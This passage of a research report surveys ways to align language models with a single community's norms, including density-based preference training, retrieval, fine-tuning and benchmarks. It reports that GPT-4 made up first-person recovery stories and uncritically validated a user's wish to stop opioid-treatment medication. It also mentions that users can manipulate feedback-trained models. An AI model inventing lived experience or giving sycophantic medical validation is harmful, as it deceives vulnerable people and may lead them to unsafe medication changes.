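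Developers have trained models on votes for years. In 2021, Askell and colleagues gave reward models a first round of training on 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million pairs of comment threads from Reddit. *WorldPM* (2025) added votes from Quora, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) treated citations as the votes of a research community. Votes pooled from many forums reflect general taste rather than one group's norms. *ComPO* (2024) found that reward models predicted Reddit votes better when their input named the subreddit, the forum where the vote was cast.

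### Why watch instead of asking

Gerard and Volkova recommend acceptance signals for communities where asking members for their preferences is expensive or could hurt them. For instance, comparing hundreds of replies about bingeing could distress the members of an eating-disorder support group. Their past behaviour costs nothing to collect and consists of reactions to real posts, not imagined ones.

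Behaviour can also reveal norms that nobody has written down. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compared comments that earn positive feedback in five subreddits with those subreddits' rules. Most of the rules were prohibitions, and none explained what makes a contribution good.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of a group's judgment can be put into words. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including readers' votes, editors' selections and moderators' removals. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared a model that saw only a text's scores on written criteria and automatic checks with a model trained directly on the texts and judgments. On short stories from Reddit, the model using written criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one about 67% of the time, compared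 with 79% for the directly trained model. Part of that lead came from cues unrelated to quality, and the directly trained model's accuracy fell towards 73% as the researchers removed more of them.

Across the tasks, community votes were harder to capture in written criteria than the decisions of gatekeepers or expert juries. This is good evidence that votes contain information a constitution would miss. But the size of the gap varied, and for jokes, written criteria captured about 85% of what the trained model could predict. The seven fields ranged from mathematics to humour and did not include support groups.

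### How density-guided response optimisation works

Density-guided response optimisation (DGRO), which Gerard and Volkova published in March 2026, produces preference pairs without asking anyone to compare answers. It assumes that the replies a community accepts in similar situations resemble one another. The method has five steps:

1. **Turn text into vectors.** A sentence encoder, a model that converts text into a list of numbers, gives every past post and accepted reply a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings lie close together.
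2. **Find similar contexts.** For a new post, the method finds the 150 most similar past posts and collects the replies that the community accepted there.
3. **Score the candidates.** Each candidate reply gets a score for its closeness to those accepted replies.
4. **Form preference pairs.** The candidate with the higher score becomes the preferred answer and the other becomes the rejected one.
5. **Train the model.** Engineers run DPO on these pairs as if people had labelled them.

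The score in the third step is a kernel density estimate. For a candidate at position x and n accepted replies at positions x₁ to xₙ, it is

score(x) = log [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ].

The exponential term, the kernel, equals 1 when the candidate coincides with an accepted reply and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ, which Gerard and Volkova base on the median distance between points, sets how quickly it falls.

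Suppose positions lie on a single line, the accepted replies are at 0, 0.2 and 1.0, and σ is 0.5. The table shows the kernel values for three candidates.

| Candidate's position | Reply at 0 | Reply at 0.2 | Reply at 1.0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.046 |

The candidate at 0.1 would be the preferred answer when paired with either of the others. Taking the logarithm changes the scores but not their order.

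### Does the score predict votes?

Gerard and Volkova first tested the score on pairs of Reddit replies, counting the reply with more votes as the one the community preferred. They name five subreddits in the text but report results for seven, which don't include two of the five. The table shows how often each method picked the preferred reply, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Subreddit | Similar contexts only | Whole community | Reward model trained on human preferences |
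|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 71% | 68% | 75% |
| Baking | 60% | 53% | 65% |
| Cooking | 57% | 51% | 72% |
| History | 72% | 60% | 74% |
| Change My View (debate) | 61% | 57% | 68% |
| Social science | 64% | 59% | 80% |
| Science fiction | 65% | 49% | 72% |

DGRO's score matched the votes in 57–72% of pairs, compared with 65–80% for the supervised reward model. Comparing a candidate with replies from the whole community worked less well in every subreddit, so the method's second step helps. DGRO came within 5% of its best accuracy with only 50 to 1,450 training pairs, depending on the subreddit, so it may be practical for small communities.

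Accuracy tended to be higher where the vote was more lopsided, and this trend was clear in four of the seven subreddits. Gerard and Volkova argue that a score that favoured one kind of reply everywhere would not show this pattern. That seems right, but the pattern would also appear if the score mainly detected replies that miss the point, since voters would mark those down heavily too.

A more basic weakness is that the test didn't compare accepted replies with rejected ones. Every reply in the dataset had at least one upvote, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. The pool of "accepted" replies included both the winners and the losers of the training pairs, so the score didn't depend on votes. It measured how typical a reply was of what people write in that subreddit. The test therefore provides evidence that typical replies attract more votes than unusual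 ones, but it doesn't establish that the score can separate acceptable replies from those that members would downvote or moderators would remove.

Gerard and Volkova then used the scores to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO. They report that the model recovered a substantial fraction of the accuracy it reached when trained on real votes. Four other models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, came within 0.6 percentage points of Pythia's result.

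### Communities without labels

The method is meant for communities that have no preference labels. Gerard and Volkova tried it on eating-disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and on Russian-language pages on the social network VKontakte that document a conflict. They compared the DGRO model with the unmodified model, the same model prompted with examples of the community's posts, and a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the community's text. The table shows how often judges preferred the DGRO model's reply.

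| Community | Against the unmodified model | Against examples in the prompt | Against ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict pages, VKontakte | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The last column matters most because it compares DGRO with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses the same text and is simpler. DGRO won 54–58% of those comparisons, a small but consistent advantage. For the Reddit group, the paper reports 58.8% in its text but 53.8% in its table. The text also reports p < 0.001. With the table's margin of error of 3.1 points, 53.8% would give a p-value of about 0.02, so the higher figure fits the reported significance better.

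In one example from the eating-disorder groups, someone wrote that they were about to binge. The fine-tuned model repeated that it was sorry they felt that way. The DGRO model acknowledged that such moments are hard, pointed to the person's progress and suggested pausing to work out what they needed.

Most of the judges were language models (GPT-5-nano, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash), each of which judged every comparison three times. To check them, three human experts per community judged 200 examples in all. The experts agreed with one another only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46), and the model judges matched the experts' majority 78% of the time. The check used a slightly different task, in which the experts compared a model's reply with a real community member's rather than with another model's. Random mistakes by the judges would make DGRO's advantage look smaller than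 it is, but a shared bias toward a certain style of sympathy could by itself produce a lead of a few points.

People and models judged whether replies were relevant and sounded authentic, but not whether they would help or harm the person who received them. The results therefore support the claim that DGRO imitates a community's replies somewhat better than fine-tuning does. A developer needs several further assumptions to conclude that it has learned the community's norms.

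### Whose behaviour the signals record

A few people produce most of the signals. *Cura* (2023) used data from Reddit users who chose to make their votes public, and found that the most active 10% cast 86% of the votes. On average, they voted about 55 times as often as the other users. People who make their votes public may be unusual, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Forum data leaves out silent readers and former members, which is a particular problem in a support group. If talk of calories made some members worse and they stopped visiting, the data would still contain posts about calories that nobody objected to. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge this gap and warn that the method may encode the values of whoever holds power.

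Moderators hold much of that power. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, surveyed 798 users of the debate forum also used in the DGRO test. Four of the five rules each had more than 70% support. But users' judgments of particular reported comments correlated only weakly to moderately with the moderators' decisions, at 0.14 to 0.45 depending on the rule. The correlations were only slightly higher when users tried to predict those decisions. A social norm requires people to know roughly what others expect, so these removals are poor evidence of one. Koshy and colleagues add that a community may have good reasons to accept such a gap, for instance to protect long-standing members' interests while the forum grows quickly.

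Communities remove many posts for reasons other than their content. In the Reddit data of *Who, Why, and How* (2026), the most common reason for removing a post was that its author had too little "karma", the score users earn from other people's votes. Low karma accounted for 87,123 removals, and new or unverified accounts for another 62,238. Only 8,129 removals were for prohibited content. A model trained on the remaining posts will learn less from newcomers, even where established members would have welcomed their posts.

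### What a vote measures

Votes sometimes follow recognisable norms. *ValueScope* (2024) found that readers of a science forum preferred serious comments, in line with the forum's rule against jokes. But people also upvote comments for qualities that few would call norms. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) looked for the qualities of highly upvoted comments in 80 subreddits, and only humour and relatability were widespread in both years it studied. A funny reply to a frightened patient could get many upvotes even if nobody thought that doctors should joke.

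Early votes influence later ones. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) used a program to pick new Reddit posts and comments and randomly give each an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later, not counting the researchers' own vote, a single upvote had raised posts' scores by 11% on average but had not reliably raised comments' scores. A single downvote had cut comments' scores by 37%. Reddit shows higher-scoring comments first, so a comment that gets an early downvote may never reach the readers who would have liked it.

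If one random vote can do this, an organised group can do more. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) warns that ordinary users can manipulate a model trained on their feedback just by rating its answers. DGRO depends less on any single vote because it averages over replies from 150 contexts, but Gerard and Volkova warn that coordinated activity could distort what it learns, particularly in communities with weak safeguards.

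### When members accept something harmful

Even an accurate record of what members accept would not show that they approve of it, because people sometimes follow customs and norms against their own judgment. Gerard and Volkova write that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", and they describe DGRO as a way of modelling what a community does. Members of some communities do sincerely approve of something dangerous.

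Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, studied six Twitter communities that discuss diet and body image, one of which presents eating disorders as a way of life. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3 on each community's tweets. An expert compared tweets from these models with tweets from an unmodified model given examples, and judged the fine-tuned model's tweet truer to the community in 248 of 300 cases.

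Chu and colleagues then gave each model questions from a clinical screening test for eating disorders. The model of the pro-eating-disorder community scored 45.0 on concerns about body image and met all three of the other criteria for high risk. The model of a community opposed to eating disorders scored 13.3 and met none. A model of people who follow the keto diet, which severely restricts carbohydrates, scored 33.3 and also met all three, though that community seems much more ordinary. These scores describe only the attitudes in the models' text, since a language model cannot have an eating disorder. The researchers built the models to identify communities at risk, and they restrict access to their code because others could misuse it.

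Pro-eating-disorder communities also give their members sympathy and a sense of belonging. A single reply can comfort someone and encourage them to eat less, and if members accept it, DGRO treats the whole reply as good. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that the method reproduces harmful norms and misinformation by design, and that any correction has to come from outside it, such as filtering the data or adding safety rules afterwards. Clinical experts helped to curate the eating-disorder data in their study, which was sensible but meant that the signal came from professionals' judgment as well as the community's behaviour.

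### When a machine follows a norm made for people

A norm that is good for a community's members to follow can be a bad one for a model. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson et al., 2026) studied five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use. Three coders with relevant expertise inferred norms from votes by comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring comments on 50 posts and discussing why members might have preferred one to the other. The researchers added norms from the subreddits' written rules and from 61 research papers. They then had GPT-4 answer 17,341 posts and used another language model to check whether the answers followed the norms.

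One norm was to share lived experience, which reassures people that recovery is possible. About 30% of GPT-4's answers followed this norm, but a model has no lived experience, so these accounts were made up. One answer read "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself", referring to the medication Suboxone. Another described starting on a dose that proved too high and advised trying a lower one. A reader who believed this advice came from a survivor might change their medication.

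Other norms also caused problems. Members jokingly call themselves words such as "addict", but these words can stigmatise people when a chatbot uses them. Members also expect replies to validate a person's feelings, and GPT-4 told someone that wanting to stop taking their medication was "completely valid" without mentioning the risks.

Mittal and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may invent experiences less often. But training on accepted replies could bring the problem back, because many of them are true first-person stories. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the stories or rewrite them as reports of what other people have found helpful. Either change would serve the purpose of the community's norm but depart from what the community accepts.

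### Unusual but valid replies

DGRO ranks unusual replies low even when the community accepts them. In the worked example, the candidate at 1.0 is identical to an accepted reply, but its mean kernel value is only 0.47. The candidate at 0.1 is not identical to any accepted reply, but its value is 0.72 because it lies between two similar accepted replies. DGRO would therefore train the model to avoid a reply that members had accepted.

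Suppose members of a support group often post that they feel faint. Most replies offer sympathy, and a few, from members who are nurses, urge the person to see a doctor that day. The group welcomes all of these replies, but a candidate reply that urges a doctor's visit will usually score lower than a sympathetic one. A preference pair records only which candidate scored higher, so even a small difference in score counts as a preference. Rare advice can be the most valuable in medicine, and a norm may well permit it even though few members are qualified to give it.

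Gerard and Volkova have a partial answer. When they plotted the DGRO model's replies on a map of real replies from one forum, the model's replies were spread among the real ones instead of forming a narrow cluster. They present the plot only as an illustration, and it cannot show whether particular kinds of valuable reply were missing. Comparing candidate replies only with real ones from similar contexts also helps. If a community usually tells people who feel faint to see a doctor, that advice would score highly.

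A related failure occurs when every candidate is far from anything the community has accepted. In an example from the paper, someone argues that certain pharmacies can safely supply semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. A community member with medical training replied that nobody can guarantee those versions are safe. One machine-written candidate asked whether there was a shortage of the drug, and the other defined the keto diet. Neither addressed the point, but the method ranked the definition higher and would have trained the model to prefer it. Setting a minimum score would exclude many such pairs, but it would also exclude more of the unusual but worthwhile replies.

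### Where its developers would use it

Gerard and Volkova consider DGRO unsuitable for aligning general-purpose models or whole platforms, where it could entrench dominant norms and hide disagreement. They would use it only to study communities unless there is governance, the community's consent and some means of redress. They think it works best for stable communities that have established norms, enough data and values that fit the purpose of the model. Aligning a model to a community that is small, polarised, changing quickly or attached to harmful norms still requires explicit human supervision.

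These limits exclude many of the communities the method was supposed to help. Informal groups that cannot afford annotation are often small, and groups that discuss sensitive subjects are more likely than most to have norms that could hurt someone. Somebody also has to decide whether a community's values are acceptable, which cannot be determined from acceptance signals. In addition, a clinic's patients usually have no shared forum. The clinic could use data from a national forum, but the model would then learn the norms of people the clinic does not treat.

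Developers who use this method still need to ask people. Gerard and Volkova want them to consult those affected before using it in mental-health forums, to let people opt out where feasible and to watch for changes in the community's norms. Consent matters even when posts are public because, as Chu and colleagues point out, many people disclose diagnoses online assuming they are anonymous.

Consulting members should be easier once researchers have studied their behaviour. The procedure that Mittal and colleagues used on votes produces a written list of suspected norms, which members could correct without labelling hundreds of distressing replies. The results of Spangher and colleagues suggest that such a list would lose some of the information in the votes, but members could object to a norm before a model learned it. They cannot do this when the norm is represented only by a dense region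 of vectors.

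## How is a model made to follow one community's norms?

Once a community has expressed its norms as rules, rated answers or local stories, developers can use them in two basic ways. They can give the model this material to read with each question, or they can train the model on it, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Members can inspect the text a model reads, and if they object to a rule, a developer can delete it the same day. A trained model needs no extra text, but nobody can identify the weights that hold a particular norm, and changing a norm usually means training again.

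### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The cheapest method is to write the norms into the system prompt, the text that the developer places before every conversation. The developer needs only the rules, or a few good answers for the model to imitate, and can update them by editing the text. This works with both closed commercial models and open ones. However, the model must process the text in every conversation, which adds to the running cost.

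How well prompting works depends on what the prompt contains. Many researchers name a community and leave the model to work out its norms. This achieves little, as Wedgwood and colleagues found when they named the user's country. Yao and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a culture, or as a person of a given age, gender and region. This brought commercial models' answers closer to people's on a standard questionnaire about culture, but it did not consistently help on open questions about concrete situations, which are more like what people ask a chatbot.

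A community with written rules can avoid this guesswork by putting those rules in the prompt. Examples in the prompt can help where a rule is hard to state. Such examples worked less well than density-guided response optimisation in Gerard and Volkova's tests, but those models were small, and larger models usually learn more from examples in a prompt.

### Looking up local text

A community may have more material than a prompt can usefully hold. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds only those to the prompt. *Collective Narrative Grounding* (Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) describes the design of such a system for local knowledge in Atlanta.

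Twenty-four residents aged 18 to 55 took part in three workshops. They stood around a satellite image projected onto a paper-covered table, traced their neighbourhood and marked places of interest. Facilitators treated them as the experts and asked for stories about particular visits instead of opinions on topics such as public transport. In the proposed system, each story becomes a record with its full text, a place, a time and the factual claims it contains. The record is also marked as unverified, verified by the community, disputed or retracted. Software suggests where one story ends and the next begins, and researchers and residents check the result.

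Gao and colleagues examined 1,000 wrong answers that models had given on LocalBench, a test of 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, to see what such stories might fix. Missing facts accounted for 31.8% of the errors, cultural misunderstanding for 23.4%, confusion between places for 12.4% and outdated information for 9.1%. They argue that local stories could address all four types, which make up 76.7% of the total. They also put 20 questions from the workshops to OpenAI's GPT-5 and counted 4 answers as fully correct, 12 as partial or vague and 3 as wrong, which leaves one unaccounted for.

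In most of the failures, the residents' stories contained the missing facts, which is unsurprising because the questions came from the same workshops. The researchers did not give GPT-5 the stories and ask again, so the improvement is a prediction. It is plausible for facts, since a model that doesn't know who runs a local programme can read the name in the stories.

Norms and opinions are harder to retrieve safely. One participant described people's shock at hearing that someone lived downtown and mentioned an idea that you can't go there after 8 p.m., but said it was "not that bad". If the software stored this as a claim that downtown is dangerous at night, a chatbot would repeat the belief that the speaker was disputing. The record therefore has to include who holds each belief.

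The method's main strength is that its collection of stories is easy to update. If residents dispute or withdraw a story, the system can stop using it immediately. Privacy is a weakness, because the details that make a story useful can also identify the person who told it. A clinic would therefore do better to fill its collection with its own procedures and information about local services than with patients' stories.

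### Fine-tuning on local material

Fine-tuning usually needs many more examples than a community can write, so developers often have a language model produce them. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, did this for Sri Lanka in four steps:

1. **Survey people.** They drew up 51 candidate values from international surveys and language models' suggestions. In an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English, 205 volunteers answered questions about them, and the researchers kept the 40 values that more than half endorsed.
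2. **Label news reports.** GPT-5-Mini matched 46,717 Sri Lankan news reports from 2009–2023 to one of the 40 values each.
3. **Write scenarios.** The same model turned the reports into about 150,000 short situations, each with a value and an explanation of how the situation supports it.
4. **Translate them.** Google Translate produced Sinhala versions, with a fixed glossary for the names of the values.

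Three Sri Lankan annotators checked 100 of the labelled reports and 100 of the scenarios, with strong agreement (0.75 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect). The researchers also translated 500 Sinhala examples back into English and found the meaning largely intact. These checks cover well under 1% of the data. The community supplied little more than a list of 40 values, and the interpretation of each value in practice came from GPT-5-Mini. Every explanation describes a situation as supporting a value, so the data contain no cases where two values conflict.

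The researchers mixed 120,000 of these examples with 50,000 general Sinhala instructions and trained three open models. For the smallest, they tried full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096. Engineers train about 262,000 numbers for this table instead of 16.8 million, and can store each community's correction in a small file.

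To test the models, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions in English and Sinhala. Each question presents two statements, A and B, and asks whether A, B, both or neither is justifiable. Some models often gave answers that fit none of these four options. The last column of the table estimates accuracy without those invalid answers, assuming the researchers counted them as wrong.

| Model and training | Accuracy, before → after | Invalid answers, before → after | Accuracy on valid answers, before → after |
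|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, full | 61.0% → 86.3% | 18.2% → 0% | 74.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 61.0% → 79.0% | 18.2% → 0.7% | 74.6% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 64.5% → 73.6% | 13.8% → 1.2% | 74.8% → 74.5% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 73.4% → 56.9% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 73.5% → 57.0% |

Much of the Qwen models' improvement came from answering in the required form. By this estimate, that accounts for about half of the gain from full fine-tuning and all of the larger model's gain. Aya already answered in the required form, so it could not improve in this way.

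That does not explain why Aya got worse. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that it needed different training settings, such as a higher learning rate or more passes through the data. They also point out that the models were trained to explain values but tested on choosing a label. After training, Aya wrote the best English explanations of any model they tested. But the Qwen models had the same mismatch and did not get worse, so the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. Language may have contributed, because Aya's developers do not list Sinhala among the languages they optimised it for. Its accuracy fell from 66% to 41% in Sinhala and from 81% to 73% in English. The researchers tested none of these explanations.

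It is also unclear how much training on Sri Lankan values mattered, because the study compares trained models with untrained ones but not with models trained only on the general Sinhala instructions. Gemma-4-31B, a larger model with no such training, scored 95.3%, and asking about Sri Lankan society instead of people in general made little difference. The test may therefore measure Sinhala ability and common moral judgment more than anything specific to Sri Lanka. A developer with similar needs should try a stronger model before fine-tuning a weak one.

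Updating this kind of model is slow. To add a value, developers would have to find matching news reports, generate and translate new scenarios, and train the model again. There is no Tamil version yet. Tamil speakers could answer the survey in Tamil, but the training data are only in English and Sinhala.

### Which answers reveal a value

Developers who collect examples directly from community members have to decide what to ask for. Yao and colleagues built their dataset, Re3Culture, to help with this decision. It provides evidence about which signals are worth collecting, but they have not trained a model on it.

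Participants chose situations they considered realistic and important in their culture. For each, they picked the relevant values, ranked them, wrote an answer and listed replies that would be inappropriate. They did this twice, once for their own view and once for what they thought their community expected. They also wrote three to five principles on each topic, for example that people in Singapore should care for their parents' well-being. A developer could use the rankings and answers for fine-tuning, the inappropriate replies as rejected answers in preference pairs, and the principles in a constitution.

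Ordinary preference pairs carry much less information about values. The researchers took PRISM's feedback on chatbots, only from conversations about values or controversial subjects, and used a language model to classify the reasons people gave for their preferences. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual content. People may not always state a value that influenced them, but a model trained on such choices will probably learn mostly to be helpful.

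The order in which participants ranked their values appears to matter. A language model rated 95.3% of participants' answers as fitting the values they had chosen. When the researchers swapped the top two values, that share fell to 84.5%, and the share of answers that clearly followed the ranking fell from 34.9% to 12.5%. Rankings were also more alike within a culture and topic than across topics. A community's priorities about family duty may therefore help with other family questions, but they may not apply to work or money.

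### Small community models consulted by a large one

Communities that produce a lot of text but have no labels could use another design. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) left a large model unchanged and trained small models for it to consult. They fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B with LoRA, each on a different collection of left-wing, centrist or right-wing news or social media.

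Each small model comments on the user's question. When the user wants a particular perspective, the large model picks the comment that best reflects it and bases its answer on that comment. For an overview, the large model summarises all the comments. It can also estimate how a population would answer by calculating the probability of each answer given each comment, then averaging these probabilities weighted by group size. Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, and the model's probabilities of "yes" given their comments are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.59.

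In one test, the models had to decide whether a given value supported an action, opposed it or could do either. Consulting the small models raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 21% to 52%, and ChatGPT's from 60% to 73%. When predicting how various American groups would answer survey questions, ChatGPT improved only from 53.1% to 56.4%. The gains were largest for political parties, which is consistent with the small models having learned from political text.

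Feng and colleagues also compared their system with prompting, which gave ChatGPT 66% on the first test. But their prompt was a general request to reflect diverse values and perspectives and contained none of the community's own text or rules, so the study cannot show that a small trained model is better than a well-written prompt. The large models are also several generations old, and newer ones may need less help.

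To add a community, developers train one more small model and leave the other models unchanged. The method also works with a closed large model, and people can read each small model's comment before it influences an answer. But every question requires running several models, and someone has to retrain a small model when its community's norms change.

### Learning a norm by taking part

Newcomers to a group often learn its norms by watching what members do and noticing when members respond coldly to them. A model that could do this would not need rules or training data. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by having a small model join two others that were discussing difficult exam questions. The other two followed a secret rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer followed the rule,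 the other two shared their reasoning, which helped the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise they replied only "No response."

The researchers invented or adapted 48 such rules so that the newcomer could not already know them from training. Giving the newcomer a record of its last ten discussions was not enough, even with help from a much stronger model. It did far better when a separate step edited its message to fit the group before the message was sent. In one version of this step, a language model imitated the established members' messages. Other versions first inferred a rule, compared accepted messages with rejected ones, or guessed what each member believed the rule to be.

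However, the editing step did not distinguish norms from habits. When established members had personal quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those too, and the versions that followed the real rule best tended to copy the most quirks. In one case, the rule was to include a particular symbol, but the inferred description also required a second symbol and two words, all of which were only quirks. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave members time-wasting habits, such as starting with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the newcomer kept copying, and its accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half, even with the strongest editing model.

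The experiment tested arbitrary rules of style, so it doesn't show whether models can learn a group's moral expectations. Real communities also give less consistent signals than the two models did. For example, a patient who stops replying to a clinic's chatbot may be offended, satisfied or on the way to hospital. Until models can tell an enforced rule from a common habit, developers should treat anything a model infers this way as a suggestion for community members to check.

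### Do trained models follow their principles?

A written constitution gives community members influence only if training on its principles has the intended effect. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked this effect for each principle separately. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 11,230 conversations, using principles picked at random from 58 in Anthropic's constitution to choose the preferred answers. They trained a second copy with only 15 of the principles, chosen by a statistical method that removes redundant ones. They then used another copy of Llama to judge whether the trained model's answer or the original model's answer better fitted each principle.

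Averaged over the 58 principles, the judge preferred each trained model's answers about 46% of the time, slightly less than chance. The first model's rates were highest for avoiding aggression (63%) and caution about medical advice (62%), and lowest for friendliness (26%) and ethical sensitivity (23%). Both models still did better than the original on standard safety tests. The model trained on 15 principles matched the other across all 58, which suggests that both learned general caution more than individual principles.

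Some of the low scores may reflect conflicts between principles, since a cautious answer to a harmful request can sound unfriendly. The judge was also a small model and may have misapplied the more abstract principles. Even so, the study shows that developers need to test each principle separately, because a model can score well on safety overall while following some principles less than before.

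Before training, when Llama used principles to choose between answers, the odds of matching people's preferences were 1.27 times as high with positive wording ("most reliable") as with negative wording ("least unreliable"). That would raise a 55% match to about 61%. After training, however, the models did best on principles about what to avoid. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that specific prohibitions are easier for models to learn than broad ideals. A clinic's rule against giving a prognosis before asking who should be present may therefore be easier to train than a rule to be respectful.

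Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training sometimes carries over to situations the examples did not cover. When they trained an older version of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

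Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some kinds of training generalize much less than others. Their results favour teaching a model the reasons for a norm over drilling it on near-copies of the test.

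### What a few hundred examples can do

Small communities rarely have thousands of examples to train on. Yao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of Qwen3.5-27B for each country on 222 to 2,060 examples from earlier surveys and cultural datasets. Even when prompts also told these models to answer as members of the culture, their values were still far from the community's. Random samples of community members, some with only about 30 people, came closer on average. The comparison is a little unfair to fine-tuning, because some of the datasets reduced a country's opinion to its most common answer. It still suggests that a few hundred examples are not enough to teach a model a community's values in general.

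They may be enough for something narrower, such as a fixed format or one frequent type of question. A developer can also have a language model expand them into thousands of examples, as in LKValues, but each expansion adds that model's assumptions. Members would have to check a sample of the examples generated for each rule, not just a sample of the whole set.

With so little data, a community will usually get more from its examples by putting some in the prompt and keeping the rest to test the model. Members' reasons are also worth recording, because knowing why one answer was wrong helps with other questions.

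### A clinic with 40 rules and 500 rated answers

Suppose a clinic has collected 40 rules from its patients, and patients have rated two chatbot answers to each of 250 questions. At 25 words each, the rules total 1,000 words and fit easily in a prompt. The ratings could provide at most 250 preference pairs. If patients' reasons resembled those in PRISM, only about 28 of those pairs would reflect a stated value.

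The clinic should therefore start with a strong existing model that works well in its patients' languages, and put all 40 rules in the prompt. It could set aside 100 of the questions for testing and store the best-rated answers to the other 150. For each patient question, the software would retrieve three or four stored answers to similar questions as examples, along with any relevant clinic procedures. If a patient asks how to tell her family about a diagnosis, for example, the prompt would include the rule about relatives, a few answers that patients liked and the clinic's confidentiality policy.

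Patients who did not help write the rules should then compare this version's answers to the test questions with those of the same model without the rules. A result of 60 to 40 over 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the clinic could detect only a fairly large improvement. The clinic should also write several test questions for each rule, because 500 ratings average about 12 per rule, and a rule about something rare, such as disclosing HIV to a partner, may have none.

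The other methods suit this clinic less well. It doesn't have enough writing by patients to train a small community model, and it should not let a chatbot experiment on patients to discover their norms. Fine-tuning is worth considering if the model keeps breaking a rule stated plainly in its prompt, or if the clinic needs a small model that runs on its own computers. The clinic could then have a language model write, say, 50 varied situations for each rule, with reasons and with cases where the rule does not apply. Patients would check some of the examples for each rule.

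Even after fine-tuning a model, the clinic should keep the rules in the prompt and compare the fine-tuned model with the prompted one on the same 100 questions. If patients later drop a rule, staff can delete it from the prompt that day, but the fine-tuned model may keep following it until engineers remove the 50 examples and retrain it.

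## How well do models predict and follow community norms?

Researchers usually test how well models know community norms by using Reddit votes, which are plentiful and tied to particular forums. Models beat chance on these tests but often misjudge what a community likes. Most of the tested models date from 2024 or 2025, and none is among the leading models of late 2026, so current models may do better.

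### Choosing the reply a community prefers

Lin and Wei wrote 12,149 questions from the 6,919 subreddits in CommunityBench, using posts from December 2020 to September 2025. Each question gives a model a profile of the community, a post and about four real comments on it. GPT-4o wrote the profiles from popular posts and comments, and the researchers chose comments that differed in popularity and emotional tone. They set four tasks:

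- **Preference:** pick the comment the community liked best.
- **Distribution:** predict how the community's approval divides among the comments.
- **Writing:** reply to the post in the community's style.
- **Identification:** work out which community produced a given set of votes.

Lin and Wei tested 17 models released between 2024 and mid-2025. The best, DeepSeek-V3, picked the preferred comment 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 39% and Grok-4 37%. Size helped only a little, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 beat the 7-billion version by 1.5 percentage points.

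Accuracy was lower in subreddits with fewer subscribers, which is discouraging for a clinic or a small support group. More detail about the community helped, with models doing best when given raw conversations, less well with a summary, and worst with only basic facts about the subreddit.

GPT-4o named the right community 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when the researchers removed the votes from the question, so it was mostly recognising the subject matter. A model can tell that a thread about sourdough comes from a baking forum without knowing what its members approve of.

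### How CommunityBench estimates votes

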